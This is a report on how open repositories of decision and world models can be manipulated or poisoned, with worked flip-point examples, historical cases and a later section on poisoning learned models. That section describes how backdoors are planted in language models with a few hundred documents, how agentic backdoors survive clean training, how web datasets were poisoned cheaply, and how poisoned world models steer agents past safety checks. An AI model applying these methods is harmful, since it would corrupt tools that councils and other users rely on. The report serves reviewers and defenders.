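# Manipulation and Poisoning of Open Repositories of Decision Models

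## What open repositories of decision models are and who relies on them

An open repository of decision models is a public collection where outsiders can publish models of some part of the world, and where people, institutions and AI agents find models to help them make decisions. Suppose the council of a river town asks an AI agent whether to build a flood wall. The agent has no flood model of its own, so it searches a public repository and picks one that a hydrologist published for the same river. It enters the value of the town's houses and the quoted price of the wall, and reports that the wall is worth building.

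In an example with invented figures, the model estimates a 2% chance each year of a serious flood that would cause $40 million in damage, and it assumes that a wall would prevent 70% of that damage. The wall would therefore prevent an average of 0.02 × 40 × 0.7 = $0.56 million in damage a year, or $16.8 million over thirty years without discounting. It would cost $12 million, so the agent recommends it. Nobody on the council has checked the 2% estimate, and probably nobody there could, which is why the town wanted a model.

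The hydrologist's model is a decision model, which means people use its output, typically an estimate of costs, benefits and probabilities, to choose between actions. Many decision models contain a world model, which predicts how some part of the world will behave, including what would follow from an action. Here the world model is the part that predicts flooding with and without the wall, and the decision model combines those predictions with prices to produce advice.

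The flood model above is a readable model, written as named variables and formulas, so anyone who doubts the 2% can find the line that contains it. A neural network trained on decades of river-gauge readings might forecast floods better, but it would be a learned model. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, fitted to data during training, and no one can tell what the network will predict by looking at them. The council and the agent are both downstream users, meaning any person, institution or AI agent that acts on a model from the repository, whether they got it directly or through a copy.

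### The repositories that exist

Repositories built for this purpose are few and small. Squiggle Hub is the closest to the flood example. People publish models there in Squiggle, a simple programming language for estimates that accepts probability distributions in place of single numbers. An author can enter the flood damage as a range from $20 million to $70 million, and the software carries that uncertainty through to the result. When the site opened, every model on it was public. Its makers hoped that users would build on each other's work. For example, one person would estimate the value of several research fields, and another would import those estimates into a model for choosing donations, which would change whenever the first model did.

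The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the nonprofit behind Squiggle Hub, has stopped developing it. QURI's founder, Gooen (2026), announced on 19 June in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would keep the site running, apply security updates and review outside contributions as time allows. QURI has no full-time employees left, but it has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep, so the site looks likely to stay up. Gooen says researchers still use Squiggle, but a repository without full-time staff has few people responsible for noticing bad models.

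CatColab is at an earlier stage. It comes from the Topos Institute, a research organisation that applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to modelling. Topos Institute's *CatColab* proposes that anyone "from citizen to scientist" should be able to contribute a piece of understanding in ordinary words, as a diagram or as a system of equations, and that the software should combine the pieces as automatically as is consistent with finding the truth. A user first picks a "logic", such as one for database schemas or biochemical networks, and states a model in it. CatColab keeps simulations and other analyses separate from the model, so a reader can tell what the author assumed from what the computer derived.

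Since early 2026, CatColab users have been able to use one model as part of another. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) illustrates this with a diagram of two variables, in which more prey leads to more predators and more predators lead to fewer prey. To model foxes, rabbits and grass, a user imports the diagram twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, instead of redrawing the arrows. In that release, the feature worked for only some of CatColab's logics.

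CatColab is so far more a place to collaborate on documents than a public repository of them. Carlson (2025) explained in *CatColab 0.2* that a new document is private by default, and its owner can open it to particular users or to anyone with the link. Search and versioning were still planned at that point. Carlson wanted versioning so that a document borrowed from someone else would not change while the borrower was relying on it. Two more releases followed within a year, and with version 0.4 out in January 2026, Topos Institute judged CatColab ready for serious conversations with experts from other disciplines about what they need from such software.

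Learned models are mostly shared through general hosting sites, which are enormous by comparison. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the best known of them, counted 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025. The models include chatbots, image classifiers and every other kind, so the number of world models must be far smaller. Learned world models are still largely research objects. *stable-worldmodel-v1*, which presents a toolkit for building and testing them, reports that most available implementations remain tied to a single publication, which makes them hard to reuse and more likely to contain bugs. The toolkit offers shared test environments, planning algorithms and baseline models. Researchers can also change the look or physics of an environment to test whether a model still predicts well.

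Dedicated sites are too new to have a long record of attacks, so most of the evidence has to come from prediction markets, open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia, and experiments in which researchers poison machine-learning models.

### The Gaia Network

The most ambitious plan for an open repository is *Gaia Network*, a December 2023 proposal for something like the Web with causal models in place of pages. A causal model represents causes and effects, so a user can ask what would happen if someone intervened. Each model has a definite target, such as one particular farm or farms in general, and a machine-readable description of the data streams that feed it and of anything its output controls. The designers call a model installed in the network with such a description a "Gaia agent".

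A farmer's planning software could query the network for the likely harvest under two planting schemes. To answer, the farm's own model would draw on what other farms' models had learned, and after the harvest it would pass back its revised estimates. The models need a common way of stating beliefs, and the designers chose approximate Bayesian inference. Each model starts with probabilities, revises them as data come in, and shares the revised version. The designers also want a common currency, and their candidate is variational free energy, a quantity from statistics that is high when a model's beliefs fit the data badly or have had to move a long way from where they started. They hope eventually to put a price on contributions that lower the free energy of other people's models, since those models have learned something from them.

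Rival models of the same river or crop would coexist in Gaia, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them. The designers contrast Gaia with Wikipedia because Gaia would not require anyone to agree on a single version of the truth.

Gaia is meant as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), an earlier and more formal plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In that plan, advanced AI helps build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers then train an AI system inside the simulation and verify mathematically that it respects broad human preferences and avoids catastrophe. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* breaks the work into learning a world model, asking people how desirable they find its possible futures, and planning against the model. People must be able to understand the world model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for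 Alignment* (Ségerie and Kolly, 2023) explains that this is because the plan assumes that no one will manage to reverse-engineer an arbitrary trained network, and that building an understandable model step by step will be easier.

Gaia differs from the OAA in two ways. The OAA separates maintaining the world model from carrying out plans, whereas in Gaia a single agent observes its own part of the world, models it, and acts or gives advice. Its designers think that constant feedback from results makes the models harder to manipulate. Gaia also drops the requirement for formal specification. It would start with loosely connected models and existing software, and become stricter later if the necessary mathematics and political support develop.

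In a March 2024 note in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad called the original OAA draft largely outdated and pointed readers to its successor, Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) places davidad's programme in a family of approaches that combine a formal statement of what counts as safe, a world model, and a verifier. An early aim on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was a common language and platform for maintaining formal world models, which comes close to a repository. On 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it was abandoning its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because it now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive soon by default. ARIA redirected the effort into the programme's tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists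 scientific modelling and decision support without unexplainable "black boxes" among the tools' uses.

Gaia has reached the prototype stage. Digital Gaia, a company owned by one of Gaia's designers, built the prototype, Fangorn, in the first half of 2023. Each Fangorn node covered one plot of land. The node selected a suitable model and data, estimated the model's parameters, forecast the condition of the land and, where the model allowed it, recommended actions. It then shared its estimates with the other nodes. The team wrote the models by using ChatGPT to distil expert knowledge, scientific literature and field reports into probabilistic code. Its main partner was Savimbo, a conservation organisation that manages community-led farming and ecology projects in Colombia. Fangorn produced a versioned assessment of a project's past and expected performance for investors, donors and buyers of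 environmental credits. The data came from public satellites and from the projects' own reports, so people with a financial stake in the assessment supplied some of its data.

The pilot's users asked for a production version, according to *Gaia Network*, but the company lacked the funds to build one. The team also did not fully implement or validate the two components of the prototype, Fangorn, that would have to deal with a hostile contributor: the free-energy economy and the trust models. The trust models are supposed to estimate how likely a dataset is to be bogus, given its source and that source's past behaviour. The designers considered both components relevant for use at scale but not crucial for a small, controlled pilot.

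### The argument that Gaia would resist bad models

The designers do expect hostile contributors, and they argue that a full network would withstand them. Their argument has two parts, which they describe as mutually reinforcing:

- (a) To the extent that users can filter out or ignore contamination, the network will converge towards a truthful body of knowledge.
- (b) To the extent that the network holds truthful knowledge, screening out contamination will be worth what it costs, however much of it there is.

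Part (a) rests on ordinary Bayesian learning. Agents start from the network's current content, update it on new observations and share the result, so new evidence eventually contradicts errors that have practical consequences. Agents will treat the content as a mixture of knowledge and contaminants, and tell them apart using trust models, which are themselves models on the same network.

Part (b) concerns the effort of keeping the content clean. As the content becomes more useful, users have more reason to keep it clean, and the more they already know, the less effort they need to spot what does not fit. On this view, bad models only add noise, even when conspirators work together to give them high weights, and "they don't replace the genuine knowledge already accumulated". The network is append-only, meaning that contributors can add to the record but cannot erase it, so agents can go back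 through earlier states, mark down the poor models and recompute. The designers compare this to an immune system and expect the network to grow more robust with every kind of bad model added to it.

Rolling back also depends on the fact that a Bayesian update can be reversed. Suppose an agent puts the odds that a dyke is unsound at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. It then receives an inspection report that would be six times as likely if the dyke were unsound as if it were sound, so it multiplies the odds by six to get 6 to 4, or 60%. If the report turns out to be a forgery, the agent divides by six and returns to 20%. The designers point out that this fails once an agent has assigned a probability of zero or one, because no evidence can then change it. Odds of zero, for example, stay at zero when multiplied by any number. An agent can assign zero without anyone having chosen that value, because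 a model with too rigid a structure gives zero probability to every possibility it leaves out.

The designers call this a heuristic argument and describe the evidence for it as extensive but indirect. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap have practical experience with how far corruption can be rolled back.

*Gaia Network* lists "built-in anti-collusion mechanisms" among the network's protections against rogue AI, but its closing list of open questions describes developing concrete mechanisms against collusion as "an open research task". The designers are encouraged by six general principles for preventing collusion that the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed. They believe Gaia satisfies or could satisfy these principles, but grant that the principles still need formal validation. They have since added that neither collusion detection nor trust modelling follows from the basic architecture, and that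 they regard both as a research bet. They also leave open whether to admit highly general AI agents to the network, since such agents might subvert its protections.

### Why openness attracts both contributors and adversaries

A small town that cannot afford its own hydrologist can reuse models from an open repository. Strangers can also check those models, and one of them may know that the river gauge was moved in 1998 and that half the readings are off. If two hydrologists disagree, the town can run both models and see whether the disagreement affects its decision. None of this is possible when a consultant delivers a single number in a confidential report.

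An adversary can exploit the same openness. Say a landowner whose field lies in the path of the wall wants the council to drop the project. The landowner may be able to achieve this without persuading the council or breaking into its computers, just by publishing an "improved" version of the hydrologist's model that puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1%. If the agent picks that version, its estimate of the saving over thirty years falls to $8.4 million, less than the wall costs, and it advises against building. The 1% figure then spreads to any other towns on the river that import the altered model as a component of their own models.

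Manipulation is any deliberate act meant to make a shared estimate or model give an answer that the person behind the act does not believe. Honest error is not manipulation, even when it does serious harm, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A 1% flood probability in a model may come from a liar or from someone who relied on old rainfall data. Poisoning is manipulation that corrupts the data, stored knowledge or weights that a model or an agent depends on, such as adding false gauge readings to a flood model's training data. Placing bets to push down a prediction market's flood probability, or opening a dozen fake accounts to vote a bad model up the rankings, is manipulation but not poisoning. In a readable model, a sceptic can at least find the line that contains a poisoned number, but in a learned model, poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when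 the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

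## Listing the points of attack and testing how easily a decision flips

Anyone who runs or relies on an open repository can start by listing the places where someone could interfere. The landowner who wanted to stop the flood wall changed one number in a published model, but could also have falsified the river-gauge data behind it, left a benefit out of its formulas, or used bad reviews to make the unaltered version harder to find.

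| What an attacker can change | Who has access | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, such as gauge readings | Whoever collects or hosts the data, and anyone who uploads an altered copy | Usually nothing, unless they compare the copy with the original |
| A parameter, such as the yearly chance of a flood | The author, anyone with editing rights, and anyone who publishes a changed copy | A different number, if they compare versions or know the river |
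| The structure, meaning the formulas and what they leave out | The same people as for a parameter | Very little, because every number on the page can be correct |
| The weights of a learned model | Whoever trains, fine-tunes or uploads it, and indirectly whoever supplies its training data | Often nothing on ordinary inputs |
| The description and ratings | The author writes the description; anyone with an account can rate, including one person with fifty accounts | A burst of praise from new accounts, or a description that does not match the formulas |
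| The outcome source | The operator of the sensor, dataset or vote, and anyone who can tamper with a sensor | A reading that disagrees with others nearby; otherwise a bad model looks accurate |
| The hosting site | Its staff, and an intruder using stolen credentials | Nothing on the site itself, though a copy saved earlier would differ |
| The channel through which an agent queries | Whoever runs the connecting software or can write to the store behind it | An answer that differs from what a person sees on opening the model directly |

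The weights are hard to defend because an attacker can try to make a poisoned model look normal. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) presents a method of altering a world model's training data to steer the decisions of an agent that plans with the model, while keeping the model's outputs close to those of a clean one. Some agents also use a world model to check whether a proposed action is safe before carrying it out. *False Prophets* (2026) points out that an attacker can get past this check by steering the model's predictions.

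An attacker who can write to the data store that an agent queries may not need to alter a model. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), researchers corrupted a knowledge graph (a database of items and the links between them) that software agents used to learn how the parts of a large codebase fitted together. The agents reasoned soundly from false entries and reached wrong answers.

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) sorts attackers on learned world models into five profiles by their access and knowledge, ranging from an outsider who controls only the sensor inputs to an insider with full access to the training pipeline. To defend against insiders and upstream suppliers, it recommends provenance records, cryptographic signing and adversarial testing before deployment. These profiles are harder to separate in an open repository, because a stranger who uploads a trained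 model has had an insider's control over how it was made.

### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want to swing one decision. The landowner cares about one wall in one town, so he or she can tailor the false model to that council's figures. The change may have to be large, but it only has to last until the vote.

A company that sells flood barriers would gain more from biasing many decisions slightly than from biasing one heavily. Suppose 200 towns import the same estimate of flood damage and the company gets it raised by 3%. This won't change what most towns decide. But if the increase is enough to make ten towns build, the company sells ten more barriers, and no council sees a figure that looks odd. Checking each decision separately would miss this, so someone has to check the shared estimate and ask who would gain from changing it.

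An attacker may also want to destroy trust in the repository. A consultant who loses business to free models could plant crude errors and then tip off a journalist. This attacker wants people to find the bad models, so filters that catch most of them are not enough. The repository also needs to be able to show quickly which models were affected and who had used them. False accusations against sound models would serve the same purpose, and making them may take less work than refuting them.

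### Computing a flip point

A simpler example than the flood wall, also with invented figures, is a barrier that costs $4 million. Without it, a town has a 10% chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage, all of which the barrier would prevent. The barrier is worth 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million, which is $1 million more than it costs, so the town builds it.

At a stated chance of 9%, the barrier would be worth $4.5 million and the town would still build. At 8% it would be worth what it costs, and below 8% the advice flips. An attacker who wants to stop the barrier therefore only has to lower the stated chance by just over two percentage points.

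An honest hydrologist's estimate could be off by that much. Suppose the 10% comes from records of fifty similar stretches of river, five of which flooded over a comparable period. If the stretches flood independently, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 50), or about 4 percentage points, which is twice the distance to the flip point. If the record-keepers had classed two of the five floods as too minor to count, the estimate would have been 6%. A figure of 7.5% in an edited copy would therefore be well within the range of honest disagreement.

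The method works for any readable model:

1. Write the net benefit of the recommended option, compared with the next best, as a formula or spreadsheet.
2. Hold every input except one at its stated value.
3. Find the value of that input at which the net benefit is zero.
4. Compare the distance to that value with the range that a competent person could defend.

For the barrier, the net benefit is p × L − C, where p is the chance of the flood, L the loss and C the cost. Setting it to zero gives a flip point of C / L = 8% for the chance, C / p = $40 million for the loss and p × L = $5 million for the cost. If a formula is too complex to solve, the reviewer can find the flip point by trial and error. Building is worthwhile at a 10% chance but not at 5%, so the reviewer can try 7.5%, then 8.75%, and keep halving the gap. An input can have several flip points or none, so it helps to plot the net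 benefit over the whole plausible range. If the model draws random numbers, as Squiggle models do, the reviewer should compare average results and reuse the same draws, or chance variation will make the flip point harder to find.

Government economists call the value at which a decision flips a switching value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending, tells officials to calculate switching values for the preferred option as a minimum. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary project that needs £2 million up front and has a net value of about £582,000. The initial investment would have to rise by 29%, to £2.582 million, to reduce that net value to zero. In the worst scenario in the example, equipment costs run 40% over the forecast every year, which would still leave a net value of £432,000.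 Equipment would have to cost about two and a half times the forecast before the decision changed, so a reviewer with limited time should check the estimate of the initial investment first.

An error in an input close to its flip point can change what gets built, whereas an error in one far from it only makes the report inaccurate. An attacker, who can compute flip points as easily as a reviewer can, also has most reason to choose an input close to its flip point, because a small change is enough to flip the decision and is easy to defend if anyone asks.

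Testing inputs one at a time misses some attacks. Each of the three inputs to the barrier model has to change by at least 20% to flip the decision on its own. But if someone lowers the chance and the loss by 7.5% each and raises the cost by 7.5%, the barrier costs $4.3 million, more than the $4.28 million it is worth, and the decision flips. A reviewer should also move all the doubtful inputs together in the direction that hurts the recommendation.

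A repository cannot calculate one flip point for all its users. A town that could build the same barrier for $2 million would go ahead at any chance above 4%, so a false 7% would do it no harm. The repository can supply the calculation, but each user has to run it with local figures.

### A flip point at the Army Corps of Engineers

In the 1990s the US Army Corps of Engineers studied whether to lengthen locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Donald Sweeney led the study's economists, who found that the costs of large-scale construction outweighed the benefits. He lost that role in 1998 and later became a whistleblower. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reports that the Army's inspector general concluded in 2000 that top Corps officials had changed data in the analysis to justify a $1 billion project.

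The economic model was an Excel spreadsheet, and much depended on one parameter, N. National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), an independent review, gives the formula for the tonnage that would go by barge:

Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) / (R − W₀)]^N

Here Q₀ is the tonnage if barge rates stay at their starting level W₀, y is the new barge rate, and R is the rate for the next-best alternative, such as rail. N controls how readily shippers leave the river when barge rates rise. Suppose rail costs $20 a ton and congestion pushes the barge rate from $10 to $12. The fraction in brackets is then 8/10, so 64% of the traffic stays on the river if N is 2, and 77% stays if N is 1.2. Longer locks appear more valuable when more traffic stays despite the queues.

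The economists began with N = 2 and later used 1.5. Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the district responsible, decided on 1.2 in June 1999. A month earlier he had joked in a meeting that the value justifying large-scale construction was 1.25, a guess based on model results he had seen since the previous autumn. This comes from the inspector general's summary of Mudd's testimony, which appears in PEER's *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001). PEER, a public employees' group, was Sweeney's legal representative, so it was hardly neutral, but the document also reprints Mudd's defence that the 1.2 came from a reasoned method, a weighted average based on a survey of grain shipments in Iowa. The Army's vice chief of staff accepted that Mudd believed in the method and issued a letter of admonishment instead of an official reprimand.

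The inspector general was harsher, finding that Corps leaders ordered the changes to reverse the study's preliminary conclusion, knowing that the changes were mathematically flawed, according to News On 6's *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data*. Other inputs besides N were also in dispute. McLeod (2000), in *Did the Corps Cook the Books?*, describes an affidavit in which Sweeney alleges that managers also cut the allowance for construction overruns from 35% to 25%, and the share of the time that towboats would help each other through crowded locks, a cheap alternative to building, from 50% to 5%.

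The National Research Council found that the Corps had made no effort to check its assumptions about N against shippers' past behavior. That criticism applies equally to the economists' values of 2 and 1.5 and to Mudd's 1.2. With no data to narrow the range, someone could move N across the flip point and still have an argument for the new value. A reviewer who had computed the flip point could have asked for evidence about N without proving anyone's motives.

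Proof of manipulation did not settle whether the locks were a good idea. The Corps reworked the economic analysis and in 2004 recommended $2.4 billion of navigation improvements, including seven new locks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unlike in an attack on an open repository, the people who changed the inputs were in charge of the study. A public version history would have exposed the change to N at once, but the remark about 1.25 came out only through a whistleblower and sworn testimony.

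### The attacker's calculation

Whether an attack is worth attempting depends on a sum much like the town's:

expected gain = chance of success × prize − cost − expected penalty

Suppose the landowner would gain $1 million if the council dropped the project, and that a convincing false model and the accounts to promote it cost $50,000. If nobody can trace the accounts, the expected penalty is zero, so the attack is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is above 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5%. At a 20% chance, the landowner's expected profit is $150,000.

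A repository can change these terms. A 10% chance of a $1 million penalty adds an expected $100,000 to the cost of an attack, which then needs a 15% chance of success to break even. Without a penalty, doubling the cost of the attack, perhaps by making new contributors build up a record first, raises the break-even point from 5% to 10%. A second reviewer for inputs near their flip points lowers the chance of success. Penalties are probably the weakest tool, because a site that accepts anonymous contributions can't identify whom to punish. Even when investigators know the names, the penalty may be light, as in the Corps case, where the three officers received letters of admonishment.

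Reuse makes an attack more profitable. If a false estimate feeds twenty decisions, each worth $1 million to the attacker, the same $50,000 attack breaks even at a success rate of 0.25% per decision. Reviewers should therefore start with the components that many other models import, even when they look dull. The formula is a poor guide to attackers who want to wreck the repository or who enjoy the mischief, since they aren't after money.

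### Reviewing a readable model

A reviewer should begin by rederiving the inputs from their sources. For the barrier, this means counting the floods in records obtained from the agency that keeps them, not in the file attached to the model. The reviewer should give any input with no source, such as N, a wide range, however precise it looks.

The next step is to vary each input, including choices that do not look like inputs. The National Research Council found that the Corps' forecast of grain traffic changed substantially with the starting year, and concluded that no one could have confidence in a forecast that depended so heavily on an arbitrary choice. Omissions take more thought to find, because checking the stated numbers does not reveal them. In the Corps' spreadsheet, all grain went to New Orleans, so shippers could not avoid congestion by selling elsewhere, and the model probably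 overstated the cost of congestion.

The reviewer can then test the model on held-back data, which its author did not use to build it. The grain forecasts, made in 1994, predicted rising exports for 1995 to 2000. Total exports of corn and wheat fell instead, so the reviewers had no confidence in the later forecasts. Rare events are harder to test. Reducing the standard error of the 10% estimate to one percentage point would take about 900 independent stretches of river, so a test on fifty would almost never expose someone who had lowered the estimate to 7.5%. Pooling several independent flood models may help where there is too little data.

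A reviewer can ask an AI system to write a rival model for comparison, but the rival needs checking too. QURI built a tool that uses a language model to write Squiggle models, and warned users not to trust its default inputs or key assumptions. Repeated runs on the same question often gave very different results. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer systems may do better.

Published figures can stay wrong for years when nobody can repeat the calculation. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians used their result to argue for austerity, and the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed for 2013 contained no other evidence on the consequences of high debt. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does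 high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the average and found growth of 2.2% a year.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, had tried repeatedly to reproduce the result and failed. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Robert Pollin, one of his professors, at first assumed Herndon must be wrong and took about a month to be convinced. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data online but had not said which series, years and methods they used. The errors came to light only in April 2013, when Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon and his co-authors the working spreadsheet.

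One formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This error became famous, but alone it lowers average growth in high-debt countries only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early post-war years for three countries, and had given each country equal weight regardless of how many years its debt was above 90% of GDP. Each of these choices alone also gives 1.9%, but together they give 0.3%. Without 1946 to 1949, New Zealand had only one high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as nineteen years of British data. Adding the row error lowers the average to zero, and a copying mistake lowers it to −0.1%.

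Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the row error and defended their weighting. Herndon and colleagues treat the row error as unintentional, so this was not an attack, but it shows how long a wrong figure can last in a paper that hundreds of others cite. A deliberate error in the same row would have been no easier to find. A repository of readable models has an advantage because the working file is public from the first day, though someone persistent still has to open and check it.

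### Attacks on record

A search of research papers found no documented attack on a dedicated repository of decision models. This is weak evidence of safety because the sites have few users, an attack could pass for an honest mistake, and an operator who caught an attack might mention it only on the site's own pages.

The closest match is a scenario in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026). An adversary downloads a dataset from an open platform, alters it to support a favourable conclusion and uploads it again. AI agents working for honest scientists pick up the altered copy, and the scientists publish what the agents find. The landowner's plan is the same, with a flood model in place of the dataset and a council in place of the scientists.

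Evidence from other systems is useful where they share the features that make such an attack work: strangers can change something that others rely on, the people relying on it seldom check it, and someone gains when it is wrong. Prediction markets, Wikipedia and public hosts of learned models all share these features to some degree. Experiments on poisoned learned models apply most directly, because a repository may hold the same kind of file. Markets are less similar because a trader who spots a false price can make money by correcting it, whereas nobody earns anything by correcting a flood model. Wikipedia's editors can often settle a dispute by looking up a date or a name, but the true chance of a flood can't be looked up.

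## Checking learned models for poisoned data and backdoors

Nobody can read a learned model's behaviour off its weights, so a reviewer has to inspect the training data, if the author supplied it, or test the model. Both checks miss some attacks because of how training turns examples into weights.

### How a false example changes a model

Take a very small learned model that forecasts how far a river will rise, using a single weight w: rise = w × rain. Honest records show that 1 cm of rain raises the river by 20 cm, so w has settled at 20. Training repeats the same step for every record:

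new w = w + 0.01 × (recorded rise − predicted rise) × rain

An attacker adds a false record in which 1 cm of rain raised the river by only 10 cm. The model had predicted 20 cm, so the error is −10 and w falls to 19.9. The next accurate record raises w by 0.001, and after 100 accurate records w is back above 19.96. If one record in every hundred is false, w stays around 19.9 and the forecasts are half a percent too low. To do serious damage this way, the attacker has to supply a large share of the data.

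Suppose the model also has a second input, t, which is 1 when a record carries a rare marker, such as a particular station code, and 0 otherwise. The forecast becomes w × rain + v × t, with v starting at zero. Each record changes v by 0.01 × error × t, so genuine records, where t is 0, never change it. If the attacker scatters 250 marked records with the false 10 cm rise among the genuine ones, v falls to about −9.2, whether there are ten thousand genuine records or ten billion. Forecasts are then about 9 cm too low when the marker is present and remain accurate otherwise.

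The first attack causes general degradation, which makes a model worse on all kinds of cases. The second creates a backdoor, with the marker as its trigger. An attacker can also aim for a targeted error, a wrong answer on a case picked in advance, such as one bend of one river, without altering the input when somebody uses the model. A test on held-back data will reveal general degradation if the decline is large enough. It will probably miss a targeted error unless the test data include that case, and it will miss a backdoor unless they contain the trigger.

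Real networks use each weight for many purposes, rather than reserving one for a trigger, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The small model still helps explain why a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough to create one.

### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, so the larger ones received more text. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes,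 received either half or twice as much per weight.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. Readers notice an increase of 50, and the successful attacks ended above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

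The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and when they tested fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant the same few documents.

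Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the team did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer. With a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, the largest model carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

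That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. But Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, and at around 500,000 tokens the attack on their largest model still sometimes succeeded. So a dose roughly the size of the 250 documents can survive post-training, though much less reliably.

Poison without a trigger seems to fade more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated seeding public discussions with comments that favoured one entity over a rival. At a dose of 0.1%, a model with 65 million weights became 18.6 percentage points more likely to prefer the favoured entity. About 40% of that shift remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. In models ten to twenty times larger, less than 15% remained, so in this case a larger model helped the defender. One possible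 reason is that a bias shows up in everyday answers, which instruction training changes, whereas a trigger rarely appears in clean training data. Similarly, in the river model, honest records correct w but don't change v.

The figure of 250 can also vary. Experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training and with its size. All four studies used language models, so the number for a flood-forecasting model could be quite different. A repository should still not be reassured because a suspicious contributor supplied only a tiny fraction of the data.

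### Getting poison into public data

For years, research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get false examples into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do so.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different pictures from those the dataset's makers saw. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

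In a simulation on their own machines, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They chose images that had suitable captions and that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified one chosen picture 60% of the time, which is a targeted error in the sense above.

The other way exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made on fixed dates and used to train models. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Editors would then correct the live page, but the false version would stay in the snapshot permanently. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

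Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check based on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The check therefore also rejects a picture that its owner has innocently resized. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones.

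A repository of decision models can have both problems. If a flood model's page links to gauge readings on a university website, somebody who takes over the address after the university's project ends may change the readings. The repository can avoid these problems by keeping its own copy of the data with a hash, and by waiting before it adds new contributions to a training set. A hash can't show whether the readings were falsified before the repository copied them.

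### Poisoned data for world models

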